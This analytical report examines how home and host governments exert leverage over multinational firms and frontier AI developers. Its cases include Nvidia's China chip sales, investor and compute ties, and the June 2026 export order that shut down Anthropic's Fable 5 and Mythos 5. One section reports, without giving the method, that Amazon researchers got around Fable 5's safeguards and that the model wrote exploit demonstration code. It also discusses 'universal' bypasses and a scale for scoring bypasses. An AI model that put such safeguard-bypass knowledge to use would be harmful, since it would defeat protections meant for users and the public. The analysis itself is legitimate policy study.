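| What counts | Confirmed divestment of a subsidiary | Any of several kinds of cutback, including suspension |
| Result | 120 of 1,404 firms by late November 2022 | More than 1,000 companies by early 2023 |

Yale would count a company that closed its shops but kept its subsidiary, while Evenett and Pisani would not. Yale also reports a number of companies rather than a share, so calculating a rate of departure would require a list of the companies that did nothing. Yale's broader measure is more informative about lost Russian sales or jobs. Evenett and Pisani's measure better shows whether companies gave up their property, though it probably understates how many wanted to, because selling a subsidiary takes time and Russia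 required official permission for many such sales. As in Vernon's theory, a company's existing investment gave the host government power over it.

Western governments had not ordered most of these companies to leave. They banned many kinds of trade and finance, but owning a Russian subsidiary generally remained legal, and much of the pressure to leave was political and moral. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to a binding order, but it suggests that a home government's appeal has limited effect when complying means losing a factory. An AI developer with no data centre in a country could leave much more cheaply, so 8.5 per cent is not a useful forecast for AI companies.

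### How national multinational firms remained

In *The Myth of the Global Corporation* (1998), the political scientists Paul Doremus, William Keller, Louis Pauly and Simon Reich compared large American, German and Japanese companies to see whether global competition was making multinationals from different countries alike. If a truly global type of company had emerged, knowing a firm's home country would have been little help in predicting how it was run, where it got its money and where it did its research.

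They found lasting national differences instead. American managers answered mainly to shareholders and financial markets. German companies had closer ties to banks, which held their shares and sat on their supervisory boards, and many Japanese companies belonged to groups whose members owned shares in one another. These arrangements affected how patient a company's investors were and how easily an outsider could buy it. Companies, especially Japanese ones, also kept most of their research at home, even when they had moved much of their production abroad. They attributed these patterns to slowly changing national institutions and ideas.

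This evidence supports Tyson's side of her argument with Reich about which companies are national, at least for the 1990s. It is a limited guide to AI because it covers three rich countries and mostly older industries, and German and Japanese corporate finance has changed since. It also describes how companies were organised, not which government they obeyed. A company with American directors and laboratories may follow a foreign government's order, as Aramco did. For a frontier developer, it is still sensible to check the three things the book studied, which are who controls the board, who supplies the money and where the researchers work.

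### Nvidia's chips and the Chinese market

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. It has wanted to sell them in China, while American officials have wanted to limit what Chinese companies can do with them. This dispute is the best-documented clash between corporate and national interests in the AI supply chain.

| Date | US policy | What followed |
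|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls cover chips above set limits on computing power and connection speed, including the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower connections, in China |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, with much less computing power |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Nvidia takes a charge of about $4.5 billion |
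| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China | Beijing discourages companies from buying the chip |
| January 2026 | The more powerful H200 becomes eligible for case-by-case licences | Beijing limits imports |
| November 2026 | New rules restrict chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China |

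Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fall within the legal limits, which from the company's point of view was compliance. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, thought it undermined the purpose of the controls, and in December 2023 she warned chip companies that she would quickly restrict any chip redesigned in this way. Both views are reasonable. A numerical limit defines what a company may sell, and a company with a large market at stake will try to sell as much as the limit allows.

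The 15 per cent arrangement also covered AMD, Nvidia's American rival. It confused the security argument, because giving the government a share of the price does not make a dangerous chip safer, and a harmless chip needs no such condition. Supporters could reply that the H20 was weak enough to sell and that taxpayers should benefit. By late August 2025 the government had not published a regulation setting out the requirement. For the H200, Washington used a 25 per cent tariff on chips brought into the United States on their way to China. It may have chosen an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this is an inference.

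*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the other conditions for H200 sales. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In his view, if Chinese programmers kept using Nvidia's chips and software, American technology would remain the standard in China, and the sales would help pay for research in the United States. Caterpillar had made a simpler version of this argument about Komatsu. Huang had an interest in the sales, so although his argument may still be right, readers should look for evidence from people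 who had nothing to gain.

Officials introduced the export controls because they believed advanced chips would help China build powerful AI and modernise its armed forces. But chips are hard to track once they leave the country. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found no sign of activity at its address, and its owners had ties to an investment firm under American trade restrictions. This weakens the claim that licensing can reliably keep chips from the wrong buyers, though it does not prove that anyone misused a chip.

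The American government was itself divided. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended H200 sales, saying they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia's case therefore had support from the office that administers the restrictions, so the dispute was not simply between the company and the national interest.

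China had a similar disagreement. Its internet companies wanted more computing power, while Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. But each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

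On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import limits are one possible explanation. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Nvidia also said that Huang had resigned on 12 November, and the new American rules came out on 16 November. All of these may have contributed, but their timing alone cannot show how much.

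Kress also said that the new rules would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. The investment bank Jefferies had estimated that the rules might cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Kress is right, Nvidia could give up Chinese sales with little loss of revenue as long as demand elsewhere exceeded supply. The same may be true of an AI developer with too little computing power to serve all its customers.

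The main factual disagreement is about how quickly Chinese suppliers would have caught up if Nvidia had kept selling. James reports that Chinese chips now dominate China's market. Huang could take this as proof that the restrictions helped his competitors. A supporter of the restrictions could answer that Beijing limited imports even when Washington allowed them, so it would have promoted Chinese chips anyway. The available evidence can't settle this, because nobody can observe how the Chinese market would have developed without the controls. Chinese AI developers' need for chips also affects how they release their models.

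### Patterns across the cases

In each of these disputes, a government had the most influence when it could directly stop or compel the disputed act. Saudi Arabia controlled the wells, France had the factory, and Washington and Beijing each controlled one end of the chip trade. An AI developer's home government usually has this advantage because the weights and staff are in its country, not because the developer is loyal, so the advantage should shrink if the developer moves important work abroad.

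Companies also obeyed orders more readily than requests. General Electric obeyed a ban at once, but Heath could not get BP to act on a spoken demand, and most Western companies kept their Russian subsidiaries. An AI developer's compliance with a request, such as the White House's request in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI, therefore needs more explanation than compliance with a binding order. The developer may have agreed with the request, feared a later order or wanted something else from the government.

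Firms sometimes obeyed an order without achieving what the government wanted. Oil companies redirected other supplies to the Netherlands, and Nvidia designed chips just within the limits. An AI developer might obey a ban on serving one country while customers there get the model through a cloud company elsewhere. Judging compliance therefore requires checking whether users in that country can still use the model.

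These conclusions all share a weakness, because open conflicts leave far more evidence than quiet compliance. Dresser's lawsuit produced briefs and court orders, while General Electric's decision took one sentence. The public learned of the Aramco owners' work for King Faisal because a Senate subcommittee released secret testimony. As an invented example, suppose governments give 100 companies an unwelcome order, and 90 obey quietly while 10 resist in public. If researchers hear about all 10 that resisted but only 10 that obeyed, half of the known cases will show resistance, although the true rate is one in ten.

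Secret resistance can distort the record in the opposite direction. A company might ignore a request, and the government might prefer not to admit that it was ignored. Evenett and Pisani largely avoided both problems by starting with a list of companies that owned Russian subsidiaries, whether or not they had made news. A comparable study of AI developers would need a list of the government requests they had received, including those that neither side had announced.

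## Listing a developer's national ties and legal exposure

Aramco's wells and Dresser France's factory gave their host governments power over both companies. A profile of an AI developer lists its equivalent ties, which are the things it needs that a government, investor or supplier could take away. The profile is best written before looking at any particular decision, so that the decision doesn't influence which ties seem important. It also needs a date, because some ties change within months.

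### What to record

- Incorporation and headquarters: which law governs the company, and where its managers work.
- Parent company: who can overrule the laboratory's own managers.
- Research sites: where the people who train the models live.
- Foreign staff: how many employees depend on a visa or could lose access under a deemed-export rule.
- Investors: how much each one owns and, separately, how many votes it has.
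- Chips and data centres: who owns them, which country they are in and whose export licence they needed.
- Revenue by country: including how much comes from a few large customers.
- Government contracts: what the company sells to each government and what it gives away.
- Laws with extraterritorial reach: for example, the EU's AI Act, or the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which can oblige an American provider to hand over data it keeps in Ireland.

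Each entry should note whether it comes from a legal filing, a named official or an unnamed source. The best material usually comes from companies that sell shares to the public, because they risk lawsuits if they mislead investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its planned stock market listing, says the company is incorporated in Delaware and has its principal executive offices at an address on Market Street in San Francisco. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that this address is a mail drop that many start-ups use. An official address can reveal little about where a company does its work.

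For every tie, it matters who can cut it, how fast, and whether the company could replace what it lost. Anthropic's computing power is a good example. Mint puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, along with up to $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, the rival developer long known as xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

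Anthropic has enough suppliers that it could probably withstand a dispute with any one of them, although spare capacity on this scale is scarce. But all of them are American companies except Nscale, which is British and rents out American-designed chips. The US government could therefore put pressure on the suppliers of nearly all of Anthropic's computing power at once.

### Seven developers compared

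The table describes the situation in late 2026 unless it gives another date. The last column is a judgement about which tie each company would find hardest to replace.

| Developer | Legal home and control | Main ties abroad | Hardest tie to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware company based in San Francisco; a non-profit foundation appoints the board | Investors from Japan and Abu Dhabi; a data centre project in Abu Dhabi | Computing power from American companies |
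| Anthropic | Delaware company based in San Francisco; seven founders share 50.1% of votes on most matters | Investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi; computing from Nscale | Computing power from American companies |
| Google DeepMind | London laboratory; its parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware company based in California | Research staff in Britain; about half of Alphabet's revenue comes from outside the US | Alphabet's money, chips and data centres |
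| Meta | Delaware company based in California; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Research in Paris; advertisers in China, who provided about 11% of revenue in 2024 | Advertising income, which pays for its AI |
| xAI | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026 | Investors from Qatar and Saudi Arabia; a planned Saudi data centre | SpaceX's American licences and government contracts |
| Mistral | French company based in Paris | The Dutch company ASML, with about 11% in 2025; American investors | Nvidia's chips |
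| Alibaba | Cayman Islands company based in Hangzhou; a group of senior managers can nominate most directors | Shares listed in New York; American-designed chips | The Chinese market and Chinese operating licences |

Governments can put pressure on some of these companies through businesses that have little to do with AI. A host government that wanted something from Meta could threaten its advertising sales, which are worth far more than its AI products. The US government is a major customer for SpaceX's rockets and satellites, so xAI has more at stake in a dispute with Washington than its own contracts.

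Britain can influence Google DeepMind mainly through its staff. The British government can regulate the laboratory and decide which foreign researchers may work there, but Alphabet could move work elsewhere. Moving would take time, and some researchers would probably refuse to go. Britain therefore has some leverage over the laboratory's future work, but much less over whether Alphabet releases a finished model.

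Mistral, often described as Europe's alternative to American AI, is outside the US government's direct control, unlike OpenAI, but it still trains on Nvidia's chips. If the US banned chip exports to Mistral, the company would keep the chips it already had and fall behind gradually, over a year or two, as competitors bought newer ones.

Alibaba has a similar but more severe problem. Documents that a congressional committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 800,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies by 11 May, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. Alibaba was one of the approved buyers, although it is on a Pentagon list of companies with military ties. American approval doesn't guarantee delivery, because Beijing can limit imports, as the dispute over Nvidia's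 H200 showed. Either government can therefore cut off Alibaba's supply of these chips. The Cayman Islands, where Alibaba is incorporated, has no comparable power.

Revenue figures need similar care. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Losing one of those customers could reduce revenue more than leaving a small country's market. A profile should also list markets the company can't serve. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned investors of future American rules against serving customers linked to China, and of Chinese retaliation against American models.

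Government contracts can matter even when they are small. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, while Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Companies also contribute to government programmes. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors to this federal programme for AI in science. They may hope for goodwill, new customers or useful research, but the size of the gift doesn't show which.

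### Gulf and Japanese capital

Frontier developers need more money than most private investors can provide, and some of the largest funds belong to Gulf governments. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he wrote that this would probably enrich dictators. He estimated that the region had more than $100 billion to invest and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

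Amodei opposed building large training data centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government might gain physical control over a powerful technology. He thought a purely financial investment carried less risk, but conceded that investors could gain influence if Anthropic hoped they would invest again. He also expected critics to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

The memo is unusually good evidence of motive because Amodei wrote it for colleagues and gave reasons that embarrassed the company. But he was also trying to persuade them, so he had some reason to play down the risk. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead another in February 2026. These investments confirm that Anthropic carried out the plan, but they are not evidence that either investor has influenced a release or a safety test.

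Amodei's concession also suggests that an investor's leverage depends on how much the company needs new money. An investor can't easily take back money it has already invested, but it can refuse to invest again. Its influence should therefore be greatest shortly before a funding round and smaller when the company has plenty of cash. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, so a threat to withhold new money would then have been fairly weak.

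SoftBank, a technology investment company, is OpenAI's largest Japanese investor and owned about 11 per cent of it at the end of 2025. It is also OpenAI's partner in building data centres and selling AI to Japanese businesses. Unlike the Gulf funds, SoftBank is a private company, so its stake is not a holding of the Japanese government. The government could still influence SoftBank through regulation, but it would have to persuade or compel the company to use its stake in OpenAI on the government's behalf.

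The US government can also restrict foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can impose conditions on some foreign investments in American companies, and the president can block them. A Gulf fund with a stake in an American developer therefore depends partly on the US government's goodwill.

### Data centres abroad

A data centre abroad gives more than one government power over it. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced one in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Emirati company, was to build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle were to operate it. The Emirates could cut off its electricity or withdraw its permits, and the United States could refuse export licences for more chips, though the existing ones would keep running.

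The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on chips for foreign data centres that might serve Chinese companies extended this kind of power. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the rule also brought Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under licensing requirements for advanced chips. A developer planning a data centre in one of those countries now has to consider how its home government views the data centre's other customers.

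How a developer uses a data centre abroad matters as much as the site's size. If the centre only handles users' requests, the developer can usually redirect those requests elsewhere, though more slowly and at some cost. But losing a site where it trains its newest model could delay a release by months.

### Foreign staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, by thezvi's count. To estimate how many could lose access to a model under an order like the one of June 2026, which covered foreign employees, an analyst also needs to know how many lack US citizenship or permanent residence, and which of them work on controlled technology. An order can remove their access within a day, but replacing an experienced researcher may take many months.

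Some people want closer scrutiny of foreign employees. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argued that foreign nationals at AI companies could pass on valuable information about research and business partners without stealing a whole model. Mint reported her warning alongside two criminal cases. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room.

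The risk of theft is real, but two cases can't show whether foreign employees are more likely than Americans to steal secrets. The OpenAI engineer is a permanent resident of the United States, so the deemed-export rule would not have required a licence for him. If the accusation is true, better security inside the building would have helped more than a stricter licensing rule. Tighter limits on foreign staff would also have a drawback for the United States, because some of the excluded researchers would work for developers elsewhere.

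### National champions and equity stakes

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", meaning companies that a government favours or promotes as serving the country's interests. The list reportedly included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the aim was to help them compete with Chinese companies abroad. The Journal relied on people familiar with the plans, who said that the timing could change (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

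The next day the Commerce Department similarly announced that it had selected 33 groups of companies to sell complete packages of American hardware, models, security and applications abroad under its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI). The groups receive help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, and selection doesn't guarantee any sales (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*).

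The two schemes have much the same purpose, and the Journal's sources may have been describing part of this programme. But 33 groups under 19 lead companies don't match a list of more than two dozen champions, and on 19 November Stan still said only that the champions were reportedly due to be named. The list, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's places on it, is therefore unconfirmed, although the export programme itself is confirmed.

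Either scheme could affect a developer's later decisions. A company that relies on faster licences and diplomatic help has more to lose by disobeying its home government. Foreign customers may also start to see it as an arm of American policy. The developer may still gain overall if the scheme brings in enough sales, and might join for that reason alone.

Trump has also said that the US government might take stakes in AI developers. When TIME magazine asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. These remarks show only that he was open to taking stakes.

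CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* relays earlier reports that OpenAI had discussed offering the government a 5 per cent stake. A source said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. OpenAI's stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. That is more than twice the roughly $30 billion the administration had spent on 43 deals with other companies, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

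The powers the administration gets from its existing stakes vary widely. It paid $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but got no seat on the board. At U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A similar veto at an AI developer could cover releases abroad or the choice of foreign testers, so the terms of any deal would matter more than its size.

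Supporters of public stakes in companies argue that these stakes protect important supply chains and give taxpayers a share of the gains. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares a government with shares in companies it regulates to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. His objection would be especially serious in AI, where a US government body, CAISI, tests the models. If the government owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic or a foreign government would find it harder to trust a favourable test result for an OpenAI model.

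### Calculating exposure

Suppose an American developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, with a quarter coming from the EU and 30 per cent of the worldwide total coming from its best model. The company wants to compare three possible losses. One is the EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, which is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue.

| Event | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
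| Maximum EU fine | 3% × $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Losing the whole EU market | 25% × $50 billion | $12.5 billion a year |
| Home government suspends the best model worldwide for 18 days | 30% × $50 billion × 18/365 | about $0.74 billion |

The suspension is the smallest of the three, but it takes effect much faster than the fine. The company loses about $41 million a day from the first day, with little time to prepare. An EU fine comes only after an investigation, and the company can keep selling while it argues its case and appeals.

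Suspensions can happen more than once. Two in a year would cost $1.48 billion, almost as much as the maximum fine, and a third would make it $2.22 billion. The model would have to be offline for about 304 days to cost the company as much as losing the EU market for a year. A company that expects repeated suspensions may also delay its next model or redesign it to satisfy the government, and the table doesn't include those costs.

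A home government can affect a developer's sales in every country, while a host government can usually close only its own market. If the order covered all the developer's models, an 18-day suspension would cost the company almost $2.5 billion. Customers abroad may also stop trusting the company. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. If customers responsible for 5 per cent of the hypothetical model's revenue left for good, the company would lose another $0.75 billion a year, slightly more than it would lose from suspending that model alone for 18 days.

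The table also mixes lost revenue with a fine, which comes out of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. At that margin, the invented company would make a profit of about $1.4 billion a year from the EU, slightly less than the maximum fine, so leaving might look sensible if the EU imposed that fine every year. But leaving would save the company less than this suggests, because developers often have to pay for computing power whether they use it or not. The company could reduce the loss if customers elsewhere were waiting for that capacity.

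To use these figures in the expected-loss rule, the company would also have to estimate how likely each event is.

### Headquarters, shareholdings and control

The location of a company's headquarters shows which government can most easily give it orders, but not whether its managers agree with them. Anthropic, for example, obeyed the June order while objecting to it. People often mistake headquarters for proof of a company's loyalty, just as they infer a researcher's loyalty from a passport. For a company, a better test is what the government could do if it refused an order.

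A large stake does not necessarily give an investor control of a company. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, but thezvi reports that they will receive shares without votes. The seven founders jointly own a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. A separate trust will elect most of the board. An analyst should therefore check voting rights, board seats and vetoes before drawing conclusions from the size of an investor's stake.

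A government or company can also have influence without owning shares. CBS News reports that the White House played an important part in returning Jensen Huang to his post as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned in November 2026. On 23 November, Trump said that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, so Nvidia's profile should list his private interest separately. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

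Google's influence over Anthropic likewise comes more from its data centres than from its shares in the company. If Google withdrew its computing power, Anthropic would have trouble serving its customers, but Google would also risk losing the $111 billion Anthropic has agreed to pay it.

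## Judging a release when the home government steps in

In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in the release of frontier models. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Both interventions came after a 2 June executive order that described government review of new models as voluntary.

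### Executive Order 14409

The order came after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. A preview version had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, President Trump rejected a draft that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed version set the period at 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

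The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in four steps:

1. Security agencies build a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
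3. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. If the partners had exclusive access for two weeks, a general release could come 44 days after the government first received the model.

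The order also states that nothing in its section on the review process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Early reactions to the order differed. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use the selection of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) predicted that participation might become nearly mandatory in practice, because refusing would risk a company's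 reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

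The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The ban on foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut both models down worldwide.

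Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name the users officials feared without giving evidence that they were likely to get the models.

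On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models still on sale had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order.

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. He wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that work with the government had produced "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5. An annex named the approved organisations, whose foreign employees could also use the model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Access now depended more on a person's employer than on nationality, since in practice even Americans could not use the model if their company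 was outside the programme.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was restored only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about adding other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

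### Amazon's warning and Anthropic's objections

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, is one of its main suppliers, and sells its models to cloud customers. Anthropic confirms that Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the order came after the government learned of their report. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon itself reportedly gave the report to the administration, and the White House then worried about Chinese access to the model.

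The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to confirm or deny the report, according to S&P Global (2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, and added that the department had evaluated the risks. Amazon's motive is unknown. It stood to lose money if its partner's models went offline, but it also develops competing models, and any cloud company has good reason to report a flaw that could help attackers.

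Anthropic accepted that the flaw existed but disputed that it was serious. It said the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and already known, and that less capable models could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic did not mention this code in its first statement but did in its account of 30 June, where it said that every other model it had tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI.

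If those tests were sound, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from China. But officials may have drawn a broader conclusion from the report, that if researchers had bypassed one safeguard within days of the launch, others might soon find a more dangerous bypass. Anthropic had conceded that perfect protection is probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it argued that withdrawing models over narrow flaws would halt new releases across the industry.

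Anthropic nevertheless added a new classifier to the product. This smaller AI system screens requests and answers, and Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The fix therefore slightly inconvenienced customers and, by Anthropic's own account, prevented little harm. The company may have considered it sensible caution or simply necessary to end the shutdown.

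Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Department had found inadequate. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so outsiders can't check Anthropic's summary against what the researchers found.

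To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic proposed that developers score each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attack then requires
- how easily other people could discover the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. A common scale would help governments decide when to act, but if developers write most of it, they might set the threshold too high.

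Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate, so it is unclear whether Anthropic accepted any limits on later releases beyond the promises it published. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier, which gave it a strong commercial reason to settle quickly.

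### GPT-5.6 and the force of a request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, which he called "bad news". *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

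Accounts differ on how much control the government had. O'Brien reports that the administration approved the customers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI said in its launch notice only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI kept the final decision if it merely told officials whom it had chosen, but not if it needed their approval.

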